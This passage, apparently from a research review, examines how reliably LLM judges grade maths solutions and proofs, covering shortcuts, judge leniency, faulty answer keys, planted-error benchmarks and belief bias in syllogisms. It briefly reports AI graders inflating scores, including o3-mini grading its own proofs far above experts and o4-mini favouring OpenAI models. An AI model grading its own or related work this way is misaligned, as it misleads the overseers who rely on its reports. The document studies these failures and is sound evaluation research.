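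In a separate comparison of successive versions within each model family, shortcuts mostly became rarer. Their share of all solutions fell from 49.5% in GPT-5.1 to 37.0% in GPT-5.4. In Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8.

A shortcut can be sound reasoning. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby, and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. This proves the answer, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. Ren and colleagues still count it as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. Their figures therefore measure whether a model used the skill a problem was designed to test, which is a stricter and more debatable standard than soundness.

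### How judging errors change a score

Suppose a share s of a model's solutions is sound. A judge wrongly rejects a share r of the sound solutions and wrongly accepts a share m of the rest. The share it reports as sound is then

measured share = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)m

Of the 56 solutions to OpenMathReasoning problems, 30 (54%) were sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 21 sound and 7 flawed solutions, so the score based on its verdicts would have been 50%. That is close to the true share, even though 16 of its 56 verdicts were wrong, because the 9 sound solutions it rejected nearly offset the 7 flawed ones it accepted. QwQ-32B accepted 26 sound and 19 flawed solutions, which would have given a score of 80%.

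The same arithmetic casts doubt on Ren and colleagues' claim that all their figures are lower bounds. They base this claim on a test against expert labels, in which their panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. If h is the true share of shortcuts, a panel with these error rates flags 0.61h + 0.17(1 − h), which is more than h whenever h is below about 30%. Most of the figures for right answers are below that. The test sample contained extra suspicious solutions, so the error rates may differ elsewhere. A separate correction based on the expert labels does raise the estimates for three of the models, but it covers all their solutions, not just those with right answers. The panel's figure for a single model's right answers could therefore be too high or too low.

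If r and m were the same for every model and added up to less than 1, judging errors would multiply the difference between two models' scores by 1 − r − m but would not change their ranking. In practice m varies between models, because a judge easily rejects unsound solutions with wrong answers but is more likely to accept those with right ones. A model that often reaches right answers by bad reasoning therefore benefits more from a lenient judge.

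### When the worse model comes first

Two hypothetical models each attempt 100 problems. Model A gets 80 right answers, 40 of them with sound reasoning. Model B gets 60 right answers, 55 of them with sound reasoning. If a judge rejects every wrong answer, accepts every sound solution, and accepts a share q of the flawed solutions with right answers, A scores 40 + 40q and B scores 55 + 5q.

| Share of flawed right answers accepted (q) | Model A | Model B |
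|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 55 |
| 20% | 48 | 56 |
| 43% | 57 | 57 |
| 60% | 64 | 58 |
| 100% (answer-only grading) | 80 | 60 |

The scores are equal at q = 3/7, or about 43%. Above that, the model with fewer sound solutions ranks first. If the judge also wrongly rejects a share r of the sound solutions, the threshold falls to 3/7 × (1 − r), because B has more sound solutions and so loses more points.

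The judges in MathOlympiadEval give some idea of whether real graders reach this threshold. Four of the 26 flawed OpenMathReasoning solutions had wrong answers, and the scores don't show how the judges graded those four, so the acceptance rates for flawed solutions with right answers are given as ranges.

| Judge | Flawed right answers accepted | Threshold at the judge's own r |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14–32% | 30% |
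| o3-mini | 14–32% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27–45% | 30% |
| o1-mini | 59–77% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 68–86% | 37% |

The two weakest judges would clearly rank A first, and the other three might. In VAIR, GPT 5 accepted 48% of the flawed solutions, while Claude Fable 5 accepted only 17%, so a newer judge could well rank B first.

Rates from planted flaws may not carry over to a benchmark, and even rates from natural errors depend on who wrote the solutions. In *RealMath-Eval*, LLM judges' scores had a mean squared error against human grades of about 2.96 on students' solutions, but only 1.17 on models' solutions to the same problems. The rates also depend on how serious the errors are. The eight judges in Yeadon and colleagues' study missed 48% of the 24 false steps on average, but most of those steps were harmless. They missed the two serious errors only about one time in eight, though two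 solutions are far too few to establish a rate.

The 43% threshold also depends on the made-up numbers. In general, A overtakes B when q exceeds (1 − r) times B's lead in sound solutions, divided by A's lead in right answers with flawed solutions. On IneqMath, GPT-5 leads Grok 4 by 39 points in solutions that passed, while Grok 4 leads by 48.5 points in right answers whose solutions failed. If those verdicts are correct, another judge that rejected no sound solutions would have to accept about 80% of the flawed solutions with right answers to rank Grok 4 ahead. Answer-only grading accepts all of them and ranks Grok 4 ahead.

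Ren and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had the most right answers, at 48.1%, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 at 46.9%. Without the answers that relied on shortcuts, Kimi-K3 led with 41.7%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.4% and GPT-5.5 at 38.0%. Gemini's place is less certain because it was on the panel of judges and wasn't allowed to judge its own work. Only two judges voted on its solutions, and both had to agree before a solution counted as a shortcut.

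These calculations assume that a judge is equally lenient towards every model. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that the researchers tried cheaper judges such as GPT-OSS-120B for checking proofs, but abandoned them because they were either too inaccurate or significantly biased towards particular models. Such a bias could reverse a ranking even if the judge's average miss rate were low.

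### Wrong answer keys

A judge often sees the reference answer, which can make its results look better than they are. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied it, the eight judges caught many more errors in solutions with wrong answers. In the 24 solutions with right answers and a false step, they caught 44% of the errors with the reference answer and 52% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A program that only compared answers would have missed the errors in all 24, but it would still have scored 0.89 on the study's main accuracy measure, above the judges' average of 0.80.

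The reference answer may also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions in HLE and judged 16 reference answers to be incorrect or physically defective. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports expert audits of six physics benchmarks, all of which had faults such as wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes. Correcting these faults raised the models' scores substantially, so answer-only grading can also understate what models can do.

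Having an LLM judge the reasoning does little to protect against a wrong answer key. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven judges 82 solutions with wrong answers and told them that each answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact faulty step without a key, but in 98 of those the same judge passed the solution when given the false key.

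Conversely, a false key that contradicted a sound solution raised the share of flagged solutions by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the judge blamed a step in the middle of the argument. A model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key may therefore lose credit for its reasoning as well as its answer.

### When checking the answer is enough

Answer-only grading is adequate when only the result matters and someone can confirm it. For example, someone who needs the prime factors of a number can check a model's answer by multiplying the factors together, regardless of how the model found them.

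Grading only the final answer works reasonably well when answers are hard to guess. On IneqMath's questions about the right sign, a model can score 26% by always choosing the most common option. In Ren and colleagues' study, the share of shortcuts was 42% on HLE's mathematics questions but only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark. They suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to search for than the formulas PHYBench requires, though they don't claim to have proved it.

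The number of attempts also matters. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, a model trained only on final answers attempted each AIME 2024 problem 1,024 times. The share of problems it answered correctly at least once was 31 percentage points higher than the share for which it produced a verified solution.

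A benchmark can discourage guessing by letting models decline to answer. Ren and colleagues told three models to plan a derivation, mark any guesses, and decline if they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. The models declined 22.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were right and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

On easy problems, adding a judge of reasoning can make a score less accurate. Ren and colleagues' panel found shortcuts in only 2.2% of solutions to textbook and easier competition problems. Suppose 98 of 100 right answers have sound solutions, and a judge rejects 10% of the sound solutions and accepts half of the flawed ones. The judge would accept about 89 solutions, nine fewer than the number that are sound, while counting right answers would give 100, two too many.

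## Grading proofs, where the conclusion is known in advance

A task such as "Prove that the square root of 2 is irrational" states its conclusion. Every attempt ends with the same true statement, so a grader can't tell good attempts from bad ones by checking the last line. If graders were lenient only because of answer confirmation bias, they should be much stricter with proofs. The comparison is imperfect because the statement in a textbook exercise is almost always true, so a grader might give every proof the benefit of the doubt. Some competition problems also ask for an answer along with the proof.

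Early LLM judges graded proofs poorly. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025), four experts graded proofs by eleven models for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. Three models then graded the same proofs using a marking scheme, a verified solution and a sample evaluation. The experts' totals averaged 4.6 points out of 42, while o4-mini's averaged 9.4, Claude 3.7's 17.5 and o3-mini's 18.7. In the worst case, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points when the experts had given them 0.9. It also ranked QwQ first, though the experts had ranked QwQ near the bottom. The model graders often awarded points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning. o4-mini came closest to the experts, but it favoured proofs from OpenAI models by 41.3%.

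### University proofs and seven judges

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test at university level, with 272 problems from ten fields, including analysis, graph theory and algorithms. Most come from textbooks and qualifying exams, and the researchers reworded them to make memorised solutions less useful. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled disagreements.

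The marks separate a failure to explain something from an actual error:

- **1.0:** the proof is complete and correct.
- **0.9:** it has one small oversight, such as a missing edge case.
- **0.75:** it has one small error that doesn't affect the rest.
- **0.5:** it has several small errors, or one that carries over into other parts.
- **0.25:** it has errors throughout, or an early one that invalidates what follows.
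- **0:** it is completely wrong or missing.

A proof passes if its mark is at least 0.9. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, compared with 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3, 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 90.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. The average marks differ less. The experts averaged 0.795, compared with 0.830 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 0.855 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.878 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.901 for Llama 4 Maverick.

The paper's abstract gives much larger inflation figures: +0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, +0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, +0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and +0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Each is that judge's highest figure in any single field. The Qwen and Llama figures come from combinatorics, where the published pass rates are all multiples of one eleventh, so there may be as few as 11 problems.

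In other fields, some judges were harsher than the experts. On complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 marked 0.14 lower than the experts and Grok 4 marked 0.15 lower. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were also slightly harsh on algorithms. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts let a proof skip routine steps in a standard calculation, while the judges deduct marks if those steps aren't written out.

Random grading error could be a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. The solvers did very well in complex analysis, and a grading mistake can only lower the score of a proof that deserves full marks. In combinatorics, many proofs deserved low marks, so mistakes would mostly raise their scores. A judge that made random errors would therefore look harsh in easy fields and lenient in hard ones. But it wouldn't look lenient overall, because the experts' average is already in the upper part of the scale.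 Llama 4 Maverick's inflated scores must therefore come from more than random error.

Opposite errors partly cancel out in these pass rates, as they did in Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on the OpenMathReasoning problems. DeepSeek-V3 had a false acceptance rate of 39.6% and a false rejection rate of 12.3%. If it graded 1,000 proofs and the experts' pass rate stayed the same, it would wrongly accept 128 and wrongly reject 83. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 Pro would give about 180 wrong verdicts.

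Even GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%. Judges are clearly still lenient when there is no answer to match. Some of these acceptances are close calls, because a judge that mistakes an isolated error for an oversight gives the proof 0.9 instead of 0.75, which is enough to pass. Gonzalez and colleagues report that many of the failing proofs in analysis were in the 0.75 band.

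The procedure may also have made some judges grade less accurately. Each judge had to return only a mark before explaining it. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max aren't reasoning models, so they had to grade a long proof without any written working. But DeepSeek-V3 had to do the same and was the strictest judge. Gonzalez and colleagues also looked at runs in which judges could write an analysis, and found that the judges often described a substantial flaw but still gave a generous mark.

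Appearance seems to have had a small effect on the marks. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical notation, but the correlations (0.17 and 0.16) account for less than 3% of the variation in their marks. They may also arise simply because better proofs contain more formulas.

### Two rubrics that differ very little

Each problem had two rubrics, and every judge graded the proofs under both. The expert rubric allows standard graduate-level theorems. The course-specific rubric deducts marks when a proof uses advanced tools without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both rubrics, and the experts revised them.

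Changing the rubric made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 with the expert rubric and 0.67 with the other. Gonzalez and colleagues call this rubric insensitivity and conclude that better instructions have diminishing returns.

That conclusion is too strong. The human experts used only the expert rubric, so a judge that faithfully applied the course-specific one should agree with them less. The two rubrics can also be very similar. For one published problem, about finding a path through a graph, both require almost the same induction, counting step and reconstruction of the path. A judge could follow each rubric perfectly and still give most proofs the same mark under both.

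The verdicts changed somewhat under the course-specific rubric. GPT-5.2 Pro's false acceptance rate fell from 38.0% to 34.4%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 39.6% to 35.1%. DeepSeek-V3's false rejection rate rose from 12.3% to 16.1%, though some of those rejections may be correct under the stricter rubric. The table gives the rates for all seven judges with this rubric, measured against the experts' verdicts.

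| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% |

### Missing an error and forgiving one

*RefGrader* divides proof grading into detecting errors, judging how serious they are, and assigning a fair score. A bad proof can get a high mark because the judge missed an error or because it found the error but deducted too little. These failures need different remedies, and the published cases include both.

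One QEDBench problem concerns the dual of a graph drawn in the plane. The dual has a vertex for every face of the original. The proof needs the original graph to be connected, because otherwise the dual's faces may not match the original's vertices one to one. For example, two separate triangles have six vertices and three faces, counting the outside. Their dual has three vertices and six edges, which gives it only five faces. Experts gave 0.5 to proofs that left out the assumption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one such proof 0.9, called the construction sound and never mentioned connectedness.

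In another problem, GPT-5.2 Pro did find the error. The task is to construct a function g that is in the space Lᵖ but in no other Lᑫ, which means that the integral of |g|ᵖ is finite but the integral of |g|ᑫ is infinite for every other q. To do this, g needs a spike sharp enough to make the integral infinite for every q above p, and a tail that fades slowly enough to make it infinite for every q below p. The solver's function failed for values of q below p. GPT-5.2 Pro pointed this out and added that the solver's repair, which adjusts a constant for each q, can't work for every q at once. It gave the proof partial credit, a score of 0.5.

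Gonzalez and colleagues call this mark highly lenient, but the proof still fails, and the mark is at least defensible on their own scale, which gives 0.5 for a single error that affects other parts of the proof.

Solutions with no mathematics in them are a clearer example, because there was no hidden error to miss and nobody could reasonably call the omission minor. When a solver timed out, the judge received a restatement of the problem followed by an error message. The experts gave these 0. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote that there was no proof but repeatedly gave 0.25 or 0.5, in one case for the correct problem context and formatting.

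In both examples, GPT-5.2 Pro had to give its mark before it wrote the explanation. It may therefore have noticed the error only while explaining, too late to change the mark, rather than seeing it earlier and excusing it.

*RealMath-Eval* describes a case in which experts gave a real student's work 2 points out of 14 and the judge gave it 11. The student simplified an expression incorrectly and then worked with the wrong function, which invalidated the proof of an inequality. The judge found the mistake but gave credit for the later steps as if the mistake were harmless. In another case, the student checked only the first few terms of a sequence before calling it geometric, and left a term out of the final sum. The judge identified both faults but deducted too few points for them.

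How much detail a proof needs depends partly on convention. *The Open Proof Corpus* instructs its human graders to mark a proof correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. Skipping a step that follows with little work is a small fault that loses one point. But calling a step trivial when it isn't immediately obvious makes the proof incorrect, and so does leaving out heavy algebra. A judge that notices an omission therefore still has to decide whether it is a small fault or makes the proof incorrect.

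### A grader that errs in both directions

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built ProofGrader, which is neither lenient nor harsh on average. It runs o3 five times on each proof, with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and takes the median mark on a scale from 0 to 7. They tested it on 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 problems from six competitions. Its mark was more than one point too high for 10.8% of the proofs and more than one point too low for 12.2%.

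ProofGrader's overly generous mistakes resemble those in QEDBench. One proof by DeepSeek-R1 depended on the claim that a certain expression is never negative, which simple counterexamples disprove. Ma and colleagues cite this as an example of ProofGrader treating a fatal error as a missing justification. This falls between missing an error and forgiving one, because the grader identifies a weak point but underrates its severity.

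ProofGrader makes different mistakes when it grades too harshly. DeepSeek-R1 began another proof with incorrect equations, then started again and found a valid argument. Human graders marked the final argument, while ProofGrader also penalised the abandoned one. ProofGrader sometimes deducted points twice for the same flaw. In a geometry proof with a sound approach, it treated all the later relations between angles and lines as unproved because one point was mislabelled.

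ProofGrader is good evidence that LLM judges don't have to be lenient, but its reported balance between leniency and harshness probably looks somewhat better than it is. Ma and colleagues compared many combinations of model, instructions and supporting material, and chose the best one using the same proofs they evaluated it on. The experts also used the same marking schemes as the grader and could consult an AI-generated judgment, which may have pulled their marks towards the machine's. When the researchers replaced the marking schemes with newly generated ones, the average error of a single o3 run rose from 0.96 points to about 1.2.

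### What a marking scheme changes

Ma and colleagues also tested six models with and without the supporting material. The table shows how many points out of 7 each model's marks were above or below the experts' on average.

| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
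| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without a marking scheme or reference solution, every model graded too generously. A marking scheme lowered the marks by 1.2 to 2.2 points, much more than a reference solution did, so rubrics can matter a great deal. QEDBench compared two detailed rubrics for the same problem, whereas this experiment compared a detailed scheme with general instructions alone.

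Adding a reference solution to the marking scheme made every model more generous again, and slightly increased the average error for all except o3. This may be because the judges used the solution to fill gaps in the proofs they were grading, as the graders in VAIR seem to have done with their own knowledge, but Ma and colleagues didn't test this.

Graders without help are generous partly because they can't tell how much progress a proof has made. Most of the proofs in this collection are poor, so an unsure grader has more room to err upwards. Without help, o3 gave both weak and strong proofs marks that were too close to the middle. It marked weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) 1.7 points too high on average, and it gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than it did with both documents.

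GPT-4o graded far too generously on a separate set of proofs by two small models. About 70% of these proofs deserved 0 out of 7, and the average true mark was below 1. Without help, GPT-4o was off by 3.9 points on average. Because the true marks were so low, it must have given the proofs an average of between 3 and 5 points.

The extra material can help a judge detect an error, as it did with o3's proof for a 2022 problem from the Putnam, a US university competition. Without the material, the o3 grader rated the proof essentially correct and gave it 7 points. With the material, it detected that an inequality fails when some of the numbers have an absolute value above 1, and gave the proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two versions of the grader disagreed most, and found that 80% were presented in a sophisticated way but had a fundamental logical error.

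It is harder to say whether marking schemes mainly help judges to find errors or to penalise them, because a scheme lists both the steps to look for and the points to deduct for each fault. In one experiment that addresses this more directly, the grader first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then gave a mark in a second pass. This cut o4-mini's excess from 0.76 to 0.32 points and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.73 to 0.53, so listing the errors first apparently helped these models to take off points. The same procedure made o3 slightly less accurate.

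Stricter wording also lowered the marks. When the prompt required graders to follow the scheme literally, Gemini 2.5 Pro's excess fell from 0.63 to 0.32 points and o4-mini's from 0.76 to 0.40. But the same instruction made o3, which had no excess to begin with, too harsh by 0.30 points.

### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

The proofs in these studies contain mistakes the solvers happened to make. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, chose a target mark at random, and planted errors that would lower the score to that mark under the marking scheme. The errors include imprecise notation and lemmas applied without justification. An error in a fundamental step usually loses points in later steps too. The human-made part of the resulting dataset, Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions.

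The main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − (Σ w·O) / (Σ w·E), with w = (i − j)² / 49

Here i and j are the marks from two graders on the 0–7 scale, O is how often each pair of marks occurs, and E is how often it would occur if the two sets of marks were paired at random. A four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than random pairing gives 0.

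Unlike an ordinary correlation, QWK falls when one grader is consistently more generous than the other. Suppose an expert gives three proofs 0, 2 and 4 points, and a judge gives them 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but the average squared difference is 4, compared with 9.33 if the scores were paired at random. QWK is therefore 1 − 4/9.33, or about 0.57.

Two experts who graded Trojan-Bench reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76. They were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions and gave exactly the same mark on 58%. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models, 14 of them in the main comparison. When given the reference solution and the marking scheme, none of those 14 reached a QWK of 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education. With only the problem and the solution being graded, the best QWK was 0.53.

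The extra material raised quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) by 0.06 on average, but some smaller models did better without it. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B often could not follow the reference solution and made things up.

Leniency was common in this test too, but not universal. When the models had both documents and their grades were decided by majority vote over 16 attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked the solutions 0.7 points too low on average. Gemini 3 Pro Preview marked them 1.3 points too high, Qwen3.5-27B 1.9 and Kimi-K2.5 2.2.

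These scores are worse than they look, because the flawed solutions are altered copies of the reference solution. A grader that has both can look for differences between them, which it can't do with a proof that takes a different approach. But an error such as imprecise notation may be subtler than most of the mistakes that models make on their own.

Trojan-Bench is well suited to separating errors a judge misses from errors it notices but treats as minor, because its creators know where every error is. But all seven of its measures only compare marks, so when Kimi-K2.5 gives 5 points to a solution worth 3, they can't show which of the two happened.

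The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.6 to plant errors in solutions from four competitions, then trained Qwen3.5-9B on these solutions. When the model had the reference solution and marking scheme, training reduced its excess from 3.2 points to 0.3 and raised its QWK from 0.02 to 0.35. The researchers set aside only 5% of the data for validation and don't describe keeping whole problems out of training, so the model may have partly learned how to mark those particular problems.

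### Choosing among eight possible marks

Ospanov and colleagues also propose a different way of arriving at a mark. Their method, MABGrader, doesn't ask the model for a grade directly. It makes the model defend every possible grade and then spends more effort on the ones that hold up best:

1. The model writes a justification for each of the eight marks from 0 to 7.
2. The same model, now acting as a judge, rates how fair one of these marks is on a scale from 1 to 5. The method converts this to a reward between 0 and 1.
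3. After trying each mark once, the method chooses which one to rate again, using the rewards so far.
4. It repeats this for 16 rounds, moving towards the mark with the best record.

The choice in step 3 is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which of several slot machines to play. The gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best, but also to try the others often enough to avoid missing a better one. MABGrader picks the mark with the highest value of

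average reward + c × √(2 ln t / N)

where t is the current round, N is the number of times the judge has rated that mark, and c is 0.25. The second term is larger for marks with few ratings.

Suppose a mark of 2 has an average reward of 0.75 and a mark of 5 has an average of 0.50, with the other marks well behind. In round 10, after two ratings for the 2 and one for the 5, their values are 1.13 and 1.04, so the judge rates the 2 again. If the averages don't change, the 2 has four ratings by round 12. The values are then 1.03 and 1.06, so the judge rates the 5 again.

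This could help with forgiven errors, because the justification for a low mark has to include what is wrong with the proof, and the judge then has to decide whether that mark is fair. The paper doesn't test this explanation. The judge is also the model that wrote the justifications, so an error it can't detect will be missing from all eight.

The table compares MABGrader with a majority vote of 16 attempts that used ProofGrader's prompt.

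| Model | QWK, majority vote | QWK, MABGrader | Average excess, majority vote | Average excess, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |

Ospanov and colleagues report that MABGrader beats ProofGrader by 26.4% in QWK, with 14% less error. The 26.4% is an average over four models, with no gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gains of 30% to 39% for the other three. It is measured against ProofGrader's prompt run on those four models, not against the o3 grader that Ma and colleagues built.

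MABGrader removed most of the leniency, but it overcorrected Qwen3.5-27B, which went from almost two points too generous to one point too harsh. Kimi-K2.5's grades ended up almost no higher than the experts' on average, but still agreed poorly with them. Many of its mistakes remained, and the generous and harsh ones roughly cancelled out.

The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't grade a proof of a new theorem. It also needs more model calls than the majority vote, because the model has to write eight justifications before the 16 rounds of rating.

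The test set is a more serious limit, because its 48 solutions come from only six problems. Solutions to the same problem share a reference and a marking scheme, so a grader that makes a mistake about one problem can misgrade every solution to it. The gap between DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.66 and the experts at 0.76 could depend on a single problem. The problems and their solutions have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them.

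## False causes and bad explanations in ordinary language

In everyday subjects, a judge can often assess a conclusion, such as that dogs are canines, without reading the argument for it, whereas the grader of a competition problem usually has to work out the answer. This could make a judge even more likely to accept a bad argument when its conclusion is true. Long before LLM judges existed, psychologists found that people are more likely to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion.

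### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises partly by how believable the conclusion is. The psychologists Evans, Barston and Pollard studied it in 1983 using syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They included valid and invalid syllogisms, some of each with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones. People often accepted an invalid syllogism when they believed its conclusion.

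In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) gave language models the same kind of test. They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world. Their examples show the four combinations of valid or invalid arguments with plausible or implausible conclusions.

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
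| **Invalid** | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

The invalid argument with a true conclusion corresponds to a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. Its premises are that no dogs are cats and no canines are cats, which doesn't establish whether any dogs are canines. The same reasoning would also lead to the conclusion that some dogs are parrots, since no parrots are cats either.

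The full collection has 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 types. Ten open-weight models classified each argument as valid or invalid, either immediately or after writing a chain of thought. The table shows the accuracy of two of these models.

| Type of argument | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
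| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it accepted 32.5% of the invalid arguments with true conclusions and 2.0% of those with false conclusions. When it reasoned before answering, it accepted 13.4% of those with true conclusions. Qwen3-14B accepted 9.2% of the invalid arguments with true conclusions when it answered immediately and less than 1% when it reasoned first.

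The models' other weakness, rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions, is harder to interpret. A valid argument can reach a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, so a model might have rejected the argument because of a premise like "all canines are cats". That would be more a failure to follow the instructions than a failure of logic. This explanation doesn't apply when a model accepts an invalid argument.

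Reasoning nearly removed Qwen3-14B's belief bias on syllogisms, but the reasoning models in VAIR still passed many flawed solutions. A grader that solves a VAIR problem itself gets the same answer as the student, which seems to confirm the student's solution. In a syllogism, the only thing to work out is whether the conclusion follows, so a model that does this has checked the argument. The syllogisms are also only three sentences long.

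Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the bias inside the models. They averaged the hidden states just before a model answered "valid", subtracted the average for "invalid", and did the same for "true" and "false". The two directions were similar in both models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical directions. Pushing the hidden state along the true–false direction also changed verdicts on validity.

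Some of this similarity could come from how the researchers sorted the arguments. They used the model's own verdicts, so a biased model's "valid" group contains more true conclusions than its "invalid" group. But the similarity stayed above 0.5 even when the models reasoned first and their verdicts hardly depended on whether the conclusion was true. So biased verdicts don't fully explain the similarity, and a model can evidently judge well despite it.

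### The SemEval-2026 competition

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, devoted Task 11 of its 2026 edition to belief bias. Entrants built systems to judge syllogisms by their form, regardless of whether the conclusion was true. One training example reads, in simplified wording, "Not all canines are fish. No fish are mammals. Therefore every canine is a mammal." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because an animal that isn't a fish need not be a mammal. One entry, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), reports that the dataset has 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid form and true or false conclusion.

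The organisers measured a "content effect", which averages two differences in accuracy, one between arguments with plausible and implausible conclusions and the other between valid and invalid arguments. The second difference would also be large for a system biased towards answering "valid", so the measure covers more than belief bias. It is 0 if a system is equally accurate on all four combinations of plausibility and validity.

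Fu, He and colleagues (2026) achieved a perfect score on the main English task. Their system uses a language model to help identify the form of each syllogism, then looks it up in a table of the 24 traditionally valid forms. Its verdict can't depend on whether the conclusion is true, because the table lists only forms. This works very well for syllogisms, but few arguments in essays, diagnoses or rulings have a form that anyone could look up.

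A language model can also do well without a table. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced the real-world terms. It reached 96.3% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15 points.

In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model translate each sentence into a logical formula, and a theorem prover then judged the argument. On 500 of the training examples, this system was 95.8% accurate, with a content effect of 2.3 points. When the same model judged the arguments directly, accuracy fell to 84.2% and the content effect rose to 14.7 points. When it was given the finished formulas and had to decide whether the conclusion followed, accuracy was 79.2% and the content effect was 20.2 points. The formulas still contained words such as "computer", which indicated what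 the argument was about. The model translated the sentences well, so its weakness was evidently in the deduction.

Kartáč and colleagues also asked how large a content effect a completely unbiased system would show by chance. The English test set has only 191 arguments, about 48 in each group, so a single mistake changes a group's accuracy by two percentage points. The measure ignores the direction of each difference, so random differences add up instead of cancelling. For an unbiased system with accuracy a and N arguments in each group, the expected content effect is about

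200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

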